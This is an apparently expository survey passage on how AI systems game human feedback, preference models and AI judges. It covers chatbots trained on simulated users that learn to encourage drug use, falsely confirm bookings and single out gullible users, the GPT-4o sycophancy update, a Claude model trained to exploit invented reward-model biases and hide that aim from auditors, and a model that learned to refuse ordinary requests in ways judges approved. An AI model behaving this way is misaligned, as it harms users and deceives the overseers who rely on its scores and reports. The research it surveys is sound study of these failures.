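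An arrow in the diagram means only that one thing *can* affect another, so the diagram can rule out an incentive but not prove one. But some systems do learn to influence their users. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation in which a recommendation algorithm learned to polarise users' views early on, so that later recommendations catering to those views would succeed more consistently.

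Whether a system learns to change its rater also depends on what its training rewards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes incentives that are present from those the learner can detect. If training counts only the immediate reward, a reply that makes the user easier to please next week gets no extra reward, and the incentive stays hidden. It can reappear when a developer compares several versions of a chatbot over a month and keeps the one with the happiest users, which may select for long-term influence that no version's own training rewarded.

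Designers can remove the incentive by cutting one of the arrows. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the recommender for the clicks it would get according to a model of the user's *original* opinions, so that changing those opinions earns nothing. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that designers usually build such a model from past clicks, which already reflect how people respond to recommended content, so the system may still adapt to its own influence on them.

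An AI system can also influence users without any incentive to do so. In the simulation from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences but did not stop it. Users' tastes shifted faster when users saw the same topic more often, which happens whenever recommendations are accurate.

Everitt and colleagues describe a more ambitious remedy that rewards the agent by the standards the user would have held if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. For the meal planner, this means predicting how the user would rate each plan after weeks with a bland assistant that never argued about calories. The agent then gains nothing by changing the user's standards, but it still gains by learning them. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to do so.

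### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns when its reward comes from users instead of paid raters. They used simulated users in four settings.

| Setting | The situation | What tends to earn approval |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user describes a temptation, such as drugs, gambling or theft | Permission to give in |
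| Booking | The user wants a flight, table, room or ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot sees | News that the booking went through |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, decides, and reports back | Encouragement, because the harmful choice turns out to be enjoyable |
| Politics | The user asks a question that reveals their opinion | Strong agreement |

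Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote thousands of opening situations for each of 28 topics, and the chatbot in training replied to them. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes a model more likely to write replies like the approved ones and less likely to write replies like the rejected ones. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until user satisfaction stopped rising.

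The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and behaved well at the start, apart from some lapses in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The trained chatbot told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small hit of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug would probably make little difference.

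Only part of this is corruption. A false booking confirmation misleads the user about what happened. In the therapy setting, the chatbot mostly exploits a standard the users already have, since they arrive wanting permission. For this reason, the 2024 preprint of the same paper calls the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person. The advice setting comes closest to corruption, because the chatbot talks the user into doing something, and the user enjoys it and therefore rates the chatbot's later replies higher.

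### Finding the few users who can be swayed

Most people in a therapy-like conversation would probably not reward a chatbot for recommending heroin. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mixed population of "gameable" users, who rewarded harmful validation, and others who rewarded sound advice. A memory note gave the chatbot background on each user, including character traits. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give those users harmful replies while treating the others properly.

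In one demonstration, a chef named Mateo tells a chatbot that he has shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. When a memory note describes him as independent, the chatbot praises his honesty and offers to explore the causes of his anger. When the note describes him as gullible, the chatbot responds to the same message by telling him that his staff and family are weak and that he should assert his dominance.

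A chatbot earns the most approval by giving harmful replies only to the users who will approve of them. If it could not tell users apart, a harmful reply would please 2 users in 100 and put off the other 98. Once it can, it gains the approval of the 2 without losing that of the 98. The danger therefore depends less on how many users are gameable than on how easily the chatbot can identify them.

The preprint tested this with populations that were half gameable, and found that removing the word "gullible" did not help much:

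- When the only clue was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original traits. The word "gullible" may have made it more cautious.
- When there was no memory note and the opening messages differed only subtly, the chatbot struggled to tell users apart in a single turn but managed it in two.
- When the opening messages were identical, the chatbot had to learn from the user's next message. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

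Paid raters are safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge it. It can therefore learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

### Why tests missed the harm, and what the safeguards did

Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots through two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test asks quiz questions and measures how much the model's accuracy shifts when the user adds an opinion about the answer. The original model scored 0.14, where higher is worse. After therapy training with only gameable users, it scored 0.21. With 2% gameable users it scored 0.13, no worse than before training, but the quiz contains none of the cues that set off the harmful replies.

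A second language model could recognise the open encouragement of harm when it read conversations like those used in training. But outside testers do not have those conversations, and the second model often missed the subtler behaviour in the booking and advice settings.

The first safeguard mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they lowered the quiz score to 0.06, which made a chatbot that still encouraged addiction look less sycophantic than the model it started from.

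The second safeguard used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before they could be used for training. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that got through.

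In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to claim false success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about the subtitles. The chatbot did not mention that the system had failed, agreed that subtitles can be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film first. Users who no longer want the ticket will not mark the chatbot down for failing to get it. This kind of manipulation is harder to detect than a false claim of success. The filter model missed much of it, even though it had access to the error messages and its instructions described hiding errors as deceptive.

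### What simulated users cannot show

The experiments show that training on feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real people. In three of the four settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was both the simulated user and the chatbot being trained, so the chatbot may partly have learned what pleases that model. The booking tool always failed, and harmful choices tended to turn out well, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A real traveller who was pleased with the chatbot at first would be unhappy to arrive at a hotel and find no reservation.

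The researchers reply that a small minority of gameable users is enough. That is a good answer to the objection that most people are sensible, but it doesn't settle how clear a training signal the minority would provide. The simulated users rated every conversation and rewarded the same things each time. Real users rate replies rarely and inconsistently, so a model might need far more data to learn the same pattern. The study also gives little evidence about slow manipulation, because training became unstable when the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns.

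An experiment on real users would be hard to justify, because it would mean repeatedly giving vulnerable people a chatbot that might encourage their addictions. The study by Wen and colleagues, which used paid raters and low stakes, supports the general idea that models learn to exploit human judgment, but it looked at models misleading raters rather than changing them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

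OpenAI has described a case in which thumbs-up ratings from users probably made ChatGPT worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A week later, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

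OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial alone. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably amplified the shift. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

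The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on whether users liked the answers.

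By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good.

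This is the company's own account, and the company calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem that signal caused. It also did not report whether the update changed what users believed or wanted. The episode is good evidence that users can approve of a worse model in the short run, but weaker evidence that the model corrupted them.

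### Sycophancy measurements in 2026

Newer studies separate several kinds of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three tests to track sycophancy through successive stages of training. SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one when the user objects. A test by Perez and colleagues counts how often a model repeats the user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language technology. ELEPHANT measures how much a model protects the user's self-image.

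In a study by Laban and colleagues, cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), models changed 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Some of those changes may have been corrections, which is why SycEval counts changes toward and away from the right answer separately. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a finding by Cheng and colleagues that AI systems giving personal advice endorse users' actions more often than humans do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical. A paper in *Nature* in April 2026, listed among the references of *Pander Score* (2026), concluded that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

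These results cannot be combined into a single rate. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* notes that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion, and that researchers usually rely on automated judges that nobody has checked against people's own sense of what is sycophantic. All three tests also score only the model's replies, so they can show that a model panders to people but not whether the pandering changes them. Measuring that change would take something like the before-and-after ratings described earlier.

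### A teacher who raises a student's standards

In September, a writing student rates her teacher poorly for comments that cut half her adjectives. By June she understands the comments and would rate them highly. Few people would call this corruption, but it seems to fit the definition, because the teacher has changed the rater's preferences and the same work now earns a better rating.

The student's approval at the end of the course does not show that the teacher changed her standards legitimately, because a student flattered into complacency would approve too. Her consent beforehand is better evidence, since she may have taken the course in order to change her standards. But children do not choose most of their lessons, and a person can also agree to be flattered.

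A better test is whether she has become a better judge. If the teaching worked, she can find faults in strangers' essays, agrees more with editors who have never met the teacher, and can spot the teacher's bad advice. A student who has merely come to admire the teacher gives higher ratings to whatever the teacher does. On this view, changing a rater corrupts her only if it raises her ratings without making them more accurate. The September ratings were too low, and the teacher corrected them.

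This works for writing because independent editors exist and broadly agree. It works less well for questions about how to live, where changing the person also changes what counts as a good result.

### Which preferences should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies that harder case. In one example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He does not want this now, but the exposure would make him a believer, and he would then want more. In another, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. She dislikes the nudges when she is tired but is glad of them once she is energised. The paper uses the same numbers to model both examples.

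| Value per step | Leave the person alone | Influence the person |
|---|---|---|
| According to the original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| According to the changed preferences | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up the person's satisfaction as they feel it at each step. Over two steps, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and influencing him scores 0 (−100 + 100). Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30 and influencing him scores 100, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist. It nudges Diana for the same reason. If someone thinks the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, no general rule that uses only these numbers will give both results.

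Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment counts.

| Whose judgment counts | What happens to Bob | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Influenced, over three steps or more | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Influenced, even in one step | Excuses any influence that ends in approval |
| The person at the start | Left alone | Can lock in early views, including bad ones |
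| The person they would have become without the system | Left alone | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Left alone | Often permits only doing nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Makes the system less capable, and still allows clickbait |
| One version chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
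| Every version, each of which must be at least as well off as without the system | Left alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

Ordinary training on human feedback resembles judging by the person at the end, because raters compare answers after reading them. That rule treats a rater the answer informed the same as one it flattered. Recommendation systems that maximise total clicks resemble the first rule.

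Judging a system by what the person wanted at the start can go wrong, even though it seems the natural protection against manipulation. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes. The rule also works against the writing teacher, because it would have held her student to the standards the student had in September.

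Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead can't plan a slow campaign of persuasion, but it may serve clickbait, which wins a click now and loses trust later. A system that plans further ahead can account for that lost trust, which is partly why YouTube explored longer planning, but changing Bob also becomes worthwhile for it.

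The last rule in the table is the most cautious one that still allows some influence. It permits teaching that both the September student and the June student prefer to no teaching. But it rules out nudging Diana, because her tired self objects. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when doing nothing is the only policy that passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

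## Exploiting a preference model or an AI judge

Preference models and AI judges make systematic errors. The model being trained tries so many answers that it tends to find those errors, including some that no human rater would make.

### How a preference model learns shortcuts

The first section's formula for predicting a rater's choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It depends only on the difference between the two scores:

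P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The training algorithm fits the scores to raters' choices by reducing a loss of −ln P for each pair of answers, where P is the probability that the network gave to the chosen answer. The loss is only 0.11 if the network gave the chosen answer a 90% chance, so training barely changes the network, but at 10% the loss is 2.3 and the network changes a lot.

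Each comparison records which answer won but not why. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one of the two answers contained a list, people chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. A preference model whose only input was whether an answer has a list would best fit these choices by giving lists a bonus of 0.64 points, because 1 / (1 + exp(−0.64)) is about 0.655. The answers with lists may have won because they were easier to read, or because the people and models that write lists also tend to get their facts right. The bonus is the same in both cases, so a language model trained on it gains 0.64 points by adding a list, even when the list doesn't improve the answer.

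A real preference model also sees the content, so it could learn to ignore the list. But it needs enough examples in which layout doesn't match quality, and spotting a list is much easier than checking a fact. Wang and colleagues call traits such as length, formatting and an authoritative tone "survivor features", because they survive when training reduces many different qualities to one score.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the effect of single traits by having a language model rewrite answers so that one trait became stronger and the rest stayed roughly the same. They tested length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 pairs of answers for each trait. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four preference models and three AI judges.

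The models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. They chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. People often preferred lists too, and the preference models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. The AI judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The study did not test confident tone separately, but jargon comes close to it because it can make an answer sound expert without making it more useful.

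Evidence is mixed on whether citations make people prefer an AI system's answer. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' choices between answers from AI systems that search the web. Citations that supported a claim raised an answer's chances of being chosen (a coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant citations raised them almost as much (0.27). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied researchers who compared answers to scientific questions and had access to the cited sources. The participants were 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival, but 1.8 points more likely to choose one that drew on a wider range of sources.

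The two groups differed in expertise and in the kind of questions they asked, so access to the sources may not be the whole explanation. Still, a preference model trained on the first group's choices would probably learn to reward citations whether or not they support the claims. The four AI judges that Hou and colleagues tested could not open the sources. All four favoured a wider range of citations more strongly than the researchers did, but they differed on the number of citations, and two strongly preferred longer answers.

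### When more optimisation makes answers worse

A preference model's errors do little harm if training barely exploits them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as optimisation against a preference model increases. Having people rate the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" preference model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller preference models on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the answers.

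The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the preference model picks the one with the highest score. The more answers it can choose from, the further the chosen answers move from what the language model would normally write. Researchers measure this distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n sampling is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

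If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score changes by

R(d) = d(a − bd)

*a* sets how fast the score rises at first, and *b* sets how quickly the preference model's errors reduce the gain. The table uses illustrative values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
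| about 148 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = a/b = 4. But the preference model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score cannot see the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

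Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, R(d) = d(a − b ln d). Its answers improved, and later got worse, at much larger KL divergences than with best-of-n sampling, so a safe divergence for one method can't be used to set a limit for the other.

Chance explains part of the gap between the two scores. Suppose the preference model's score is the true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error are normally distributed with the same spread. The highest-scoring answer will usually have an error that raised its score, and each extra point of score will bring only half a point of quality on average. Random error of this kind slows the improvement in quality but never reverses it.

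Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those the preference model was trained on. Suppose no answer in the training data was longer than 500 words, and the longer answers were better. The preference model may still give higher scores for length at 2,000 words, where more text makes the answer worse. Using larger preference models or training them on more comparisons reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, preference models of every size did little better than guessing.

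Later work has found similar curves in training methods that skip the preference model and adjust the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's choices as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

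Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that training allows. Comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns, since doubling the gain that the data can support means quadrupling ln M, for example by going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. The rule also suggests when to stop. K should grow about as fast as ln M, because optimising harder than the data can support risks making the answers worse.

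Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The rule explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gains. For the smallest preference model, ln M fitted almost as well as the square root of ln M, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for this exact formula. In both this study and the original one, a model produced the labels, so neither study captures the mistakes human raters make.

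### A model trained to exploit known biases

In these experiments, models found a preference model's errors by trial and error during training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had already been given text about such errors, then tested whether auditors could work out what it was doing.

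The researchers invented 52 biases and wrote documents, such as news articles and paper abstracts, that presented them as real findings about preference models. According to these documents, preference models score recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it does not belong, and score answers lower when they tell people to see a doctor. The researchers trained the model on these documents, then trained it further by rewarding it for exploiting 47 of the biases. This further training also taught it not to reveal why it behaved this way, even under persistent questioning.

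The model then began to exploit the five remaining biases, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. It also picked up new ones. When the researchers gave it several news articles, one of which said that preference models reward blocks of computer code, it sometimes added a pointless code block to its answer about a different article. It did this less when the article attributed a bias to someone else, such as mathematicians. Without the invented documents, the same training produced much less of this behaviour. The model had therefore learned to exploit such biases more generally, not just the 47 it was trained on.

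Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself and identify more than 90% of the biases. Two teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to a recognisable topic or pattern.

| Team | What it could use | How it found the cause | Total researcher-hours |
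|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | A feature linked to preference-model biases led to the invented documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | It catalogued odd behaviours, then found a similar feature | 31 |
| 3 | Training data and conversations with the model, but no sparse autoencoders | It started the model's replies for it, saw mentions of reward models, and searched the data | 10 |
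| 4 | Conversations with the model only | It did not find the cause | More than 70 |

Team 3 also found the documents by searching the data for the names of two fictional people in one training example. By luck, one of the names appeared in an invented document. Team 4, whose access resembled that of an outside auditor, found less than 15% of the behaviours. Its task was possible in principle, since Team 3 had got the model to make revealing statements through conversation alone. But Team 4 could not check its theories against the training data, so it could not rule out the simpler explanation that the model had been trained directly on each odd habit.

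Access to the data seems to have mattered more than the sparse autoencoders. Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search for documents with a similar meaning could have replaced Team 1's method. The data was also unusually helpful, because about one document in 10,000 described the biases outright. When a model picks up a bias from thousands of ordinary comparisons, there is no such document to find. There were only four teams, and they differed in size and background, so their times are weak evidence of which method is fastest.

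*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, December 2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. It used a simpler method that trains directly on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The new model also exploited biases left out of its training.

The replicated model was harder to question than the original. In the Anthropic study, two ways of getting the model to speak outside its usual role as an assistant revealed the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts. In the replication, both almost never worked once the model had learned to hide its aim. A sparse autoencoder did reveal a feature that became active when the model exploited a bias, such as by adding an irrelevant film recommendation. However, the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor might not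 have recognised what it meant. No teams took part in the replication to test this.

### When the grader is an AI judge

A preference model only outputs a score, whereas an AI judge can follow written instructions and explain its verdict. This has not stopped models from gaming it. Akter and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on four tasks with GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B as the judge, and sorted the gaming into three categories:

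- Format exploitation adds headers, bullet points and similar structure that raise the score whatever the content.
- Verbosity inflation makes the answer longer without adding information.
- Reasoning manipulation reaches a correct answer through invalid steps.

On a summarising task, the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores fell over ten stages of training, from 0.84 to 0.61 with GPT-4 as the judge and from 0.79 to 0.58 with Llama-3-70B. Some outputs became 40% longer without adding information. Human annotators classified between 15.9% and 21.3% of outputs as gaming the judge, depending on the task and judge. The rate was highest on tasks about safety and refusing harmful requests, and slightly higher for GPT-4 than for Llama-3-70B on every task.

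The layout test described in the first section changes an answer's format and has the judge score it again, so it catches only gaming that depends on format. Akter and colleagues also tried it on confident falsehoods, sycophantic agreement and invented citations. It caught 12% to 18% of them, because a false statement still appeals to the judge when the layout changes. Tracking how well the judge's scores matched human scores caught 67% to 71% of them.

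Many developers now use reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before giving a verdict, as judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether written reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit. They used a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, some with written reasoning and some without. They then used each small judge to train language models.

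Judges that didn't reason failed at every size, as Gao and colleagues had described. The small judge eventually gave almost every model in training top marks, while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Models trained with reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from the gold judge, which looked like a success.

When the researchers then read the answers, they found that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround each refusal with text that led judges to approve it. For example, it refused to write a short essay on good habits. The pattern was consistent across the roughly 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to describe this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

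The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. The small model scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. That placed it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, which scored 92.4%. Two other small models trained in the same way did not do as well on this test, so the result depends partly on the starting model. The study did not test the stronger judges released since.

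This result also weakens the evidence from gold-model experiments in general. These experiments can detect overoptimisation only when the gold model is harder to fool than the model used for training. If both models make the same mistake, the gold score will keep rising while the answers become useless, and people will notice the problem only by reading the answers.

### Correcting known biases

Developers can train a preference model on examples that contradict its shortcuts. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs of responses to the training data in which the padded, flattering or vague response is marked as worse. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its performance on a standard test of preference models stayed about the same. The improvement is modest, and the method works only for biases that somebody has already noticed.

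Developers can also harden an AI judge against known tricks. Akter and colleagues report that this lowered the rate of gaming from 19.2% to 12.4%. In a separate test, they monitored training for gaming and responded to it, for example by lowering the scores of answers that relied on formatting or by switching judges at random. People then preferred the trained model's answers 60.4% of the time, up from 52.1%.

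### Rubrics and stronger judges

A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain, which ought to leave less room for style to affect the grade. Liu and colleagues had the gold judge write rubrics for a judge that did not reason. With the rubrics, an untrained judge's agreement with the gold judge rose from 42 to 61, where 100 is perfect agreement. A trained judge's agreement rose from 87.8 to 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge's 89.3. But language models trained against the judge with rubrics exploited it, and their scores from the gold judge fell.

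Agreement on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how reliable a judge will be in training. The fixed set contains the kinds of answers that models already write, but training pushes the model toward unusual answers that the judge gets wrong.

Judges that wrote about 200 tokens of reasoning before each verdict were harder to exploit than those that wrote about 43, and judges that wrote almost 1,000 gave the best results by the gold judge's scores. But training against the judges with the longest reasoning also produced the deceptive refusals. Those judges had learned by copying the gold judge's reasoning, and reasoning judges trained without examples of that reasoning were exploited in the usual way. One plausible explanation is that copying removed the small judges' own weaknesses but left those they shared with the gold judge. A stronger judge is still useful, but its approval is weak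 evidence that it has not been fooled.

### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Another defence is to average the scores of several judges, so that an answer cannot win by exploiting just one. As with majority votes among raters, this does little about mistakes that the judges share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for J judges whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ:

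variance of the average error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging the scores of ten judges with unrelated errors cuts the error variance from σ² to 0.10σ². If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.55σ², about what two judges with unrelated errors would achieve. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot bring it below 0.5σ².

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking, especially when their members were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately, but some tricks still fooled every member. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an ensemble gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but late in training its reward kept rising while the model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026)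 proves that a growing ensemble leads to the best possible model only if its members' errors cancel out. If the members share a bias, the ensemble leads to the model that is best by the biased standard.

Developers can also lower an answer's score when the judges in an ensemble disagree about it. This discourages answers that exploit only some of the judges, but it does nothing about errors that all of them share. If three judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three may be overrating it by 3 points. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot distinguish these cases, so developers need outside evidence, such as a human rating or a program that checks the answer. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two sources of different kinds, because random error in a single source looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.

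Another kind of penalty lowers the reward as the model's KL divergence from its starting point grows. Gao and colleagues found that this had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Liu and colleagues found that it did not prevent models from exploiting judges that do not reason. Both results may depend on the settings, but they suggest the penalty limits the damage without making the judge more accurate.

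### Fresh human labels

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes, so that the preference model is trained on the kind of answers it currently has to judge. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. In each round they collected preferences on the latest model's answers, trained a new preference model and optimised against it. A larger model again supplied the preferences in place of human raters.

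After one round, too much optimisation drove the gold score below the starting model's, but after four rounds the score stayed positive at the same distance from the starting model. Keeping all the old comparisons worked better than using only the newest ones. Restarting each round from the original language model was safest, because a model that had already gone wrong was hard to repair.

Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues had predicted these diminishing returns. By their formula, splitting the same total optimisation into k rounds adds b × d × ln k to the true reward, so the second round adds more than twice as much as the fourth.

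Combining preference models from different rounds, either by averaging their scores or by taking the lowest, did not beat keeping all the comparisons, but with larger preference models both methods came close by the fourth round. This fits the theory about shared errors, since new comparisons add outside information that recombining old scores does not.

The experiment assumes that new labels are correct because it defines the gold model's preferences as the truth, but human raters make mistakes. If they approve answers with invented statistics, as the raters in Wen and colleagues' study did, each new round of labels will teach the preference model to approve such answers too.

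## Models that act on what they believe the grader rewards

The models in the previous section mostly found their judges' mistakes by trial and error. A model can also form a belief about what its grader rewards and act on that belief, even when its users or developers want something else. Researchers call this reward-seeking. The grader may be a scoring program used in training, an automated test, or a monitor that watches the model as it works.

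A user asked a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) includes this example. The researchers picked it by hand, so it shows that the behaviour exists but not how common it is. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and the rest work at OpenAI.

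### Reward-seeking without reward hacking, and the reverse

A model is reward hacking if it gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. It is reward-seeking if it considers what would score well and acts accordingly. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives examples of models that do one, the other, both or neither.

Reasoning about oversight, which some researchers call metagaming, also differs from reward-seeking. It means thinking about grading or monitoring that is not part of the scenario in the prompt. The study's companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out that a model can do this and then ignore what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker may get all its beliefs about the grader from the scenario itself. The suspicious model and the examiner in this table illustrate these two cases, and the other rows follow Meinke's examples.

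| What happens | Reward hacking | Reward-seeking | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boat in a racing game goes round in circles collecting points and never finishes. The agent steering it has no concept of a grader | Yes | No | No |
| A model could write code that only passes the tests, but expects a grader to catch this and solves the task properly | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same model expects the trick to score well, and uses it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
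| A model suspects that it is in a test, and does what the user asked anyway | No | No | Yes |
| A scenario includes an examiner who likes short answers, and the model shortens its answer to please the examiner | No | Yes | No |
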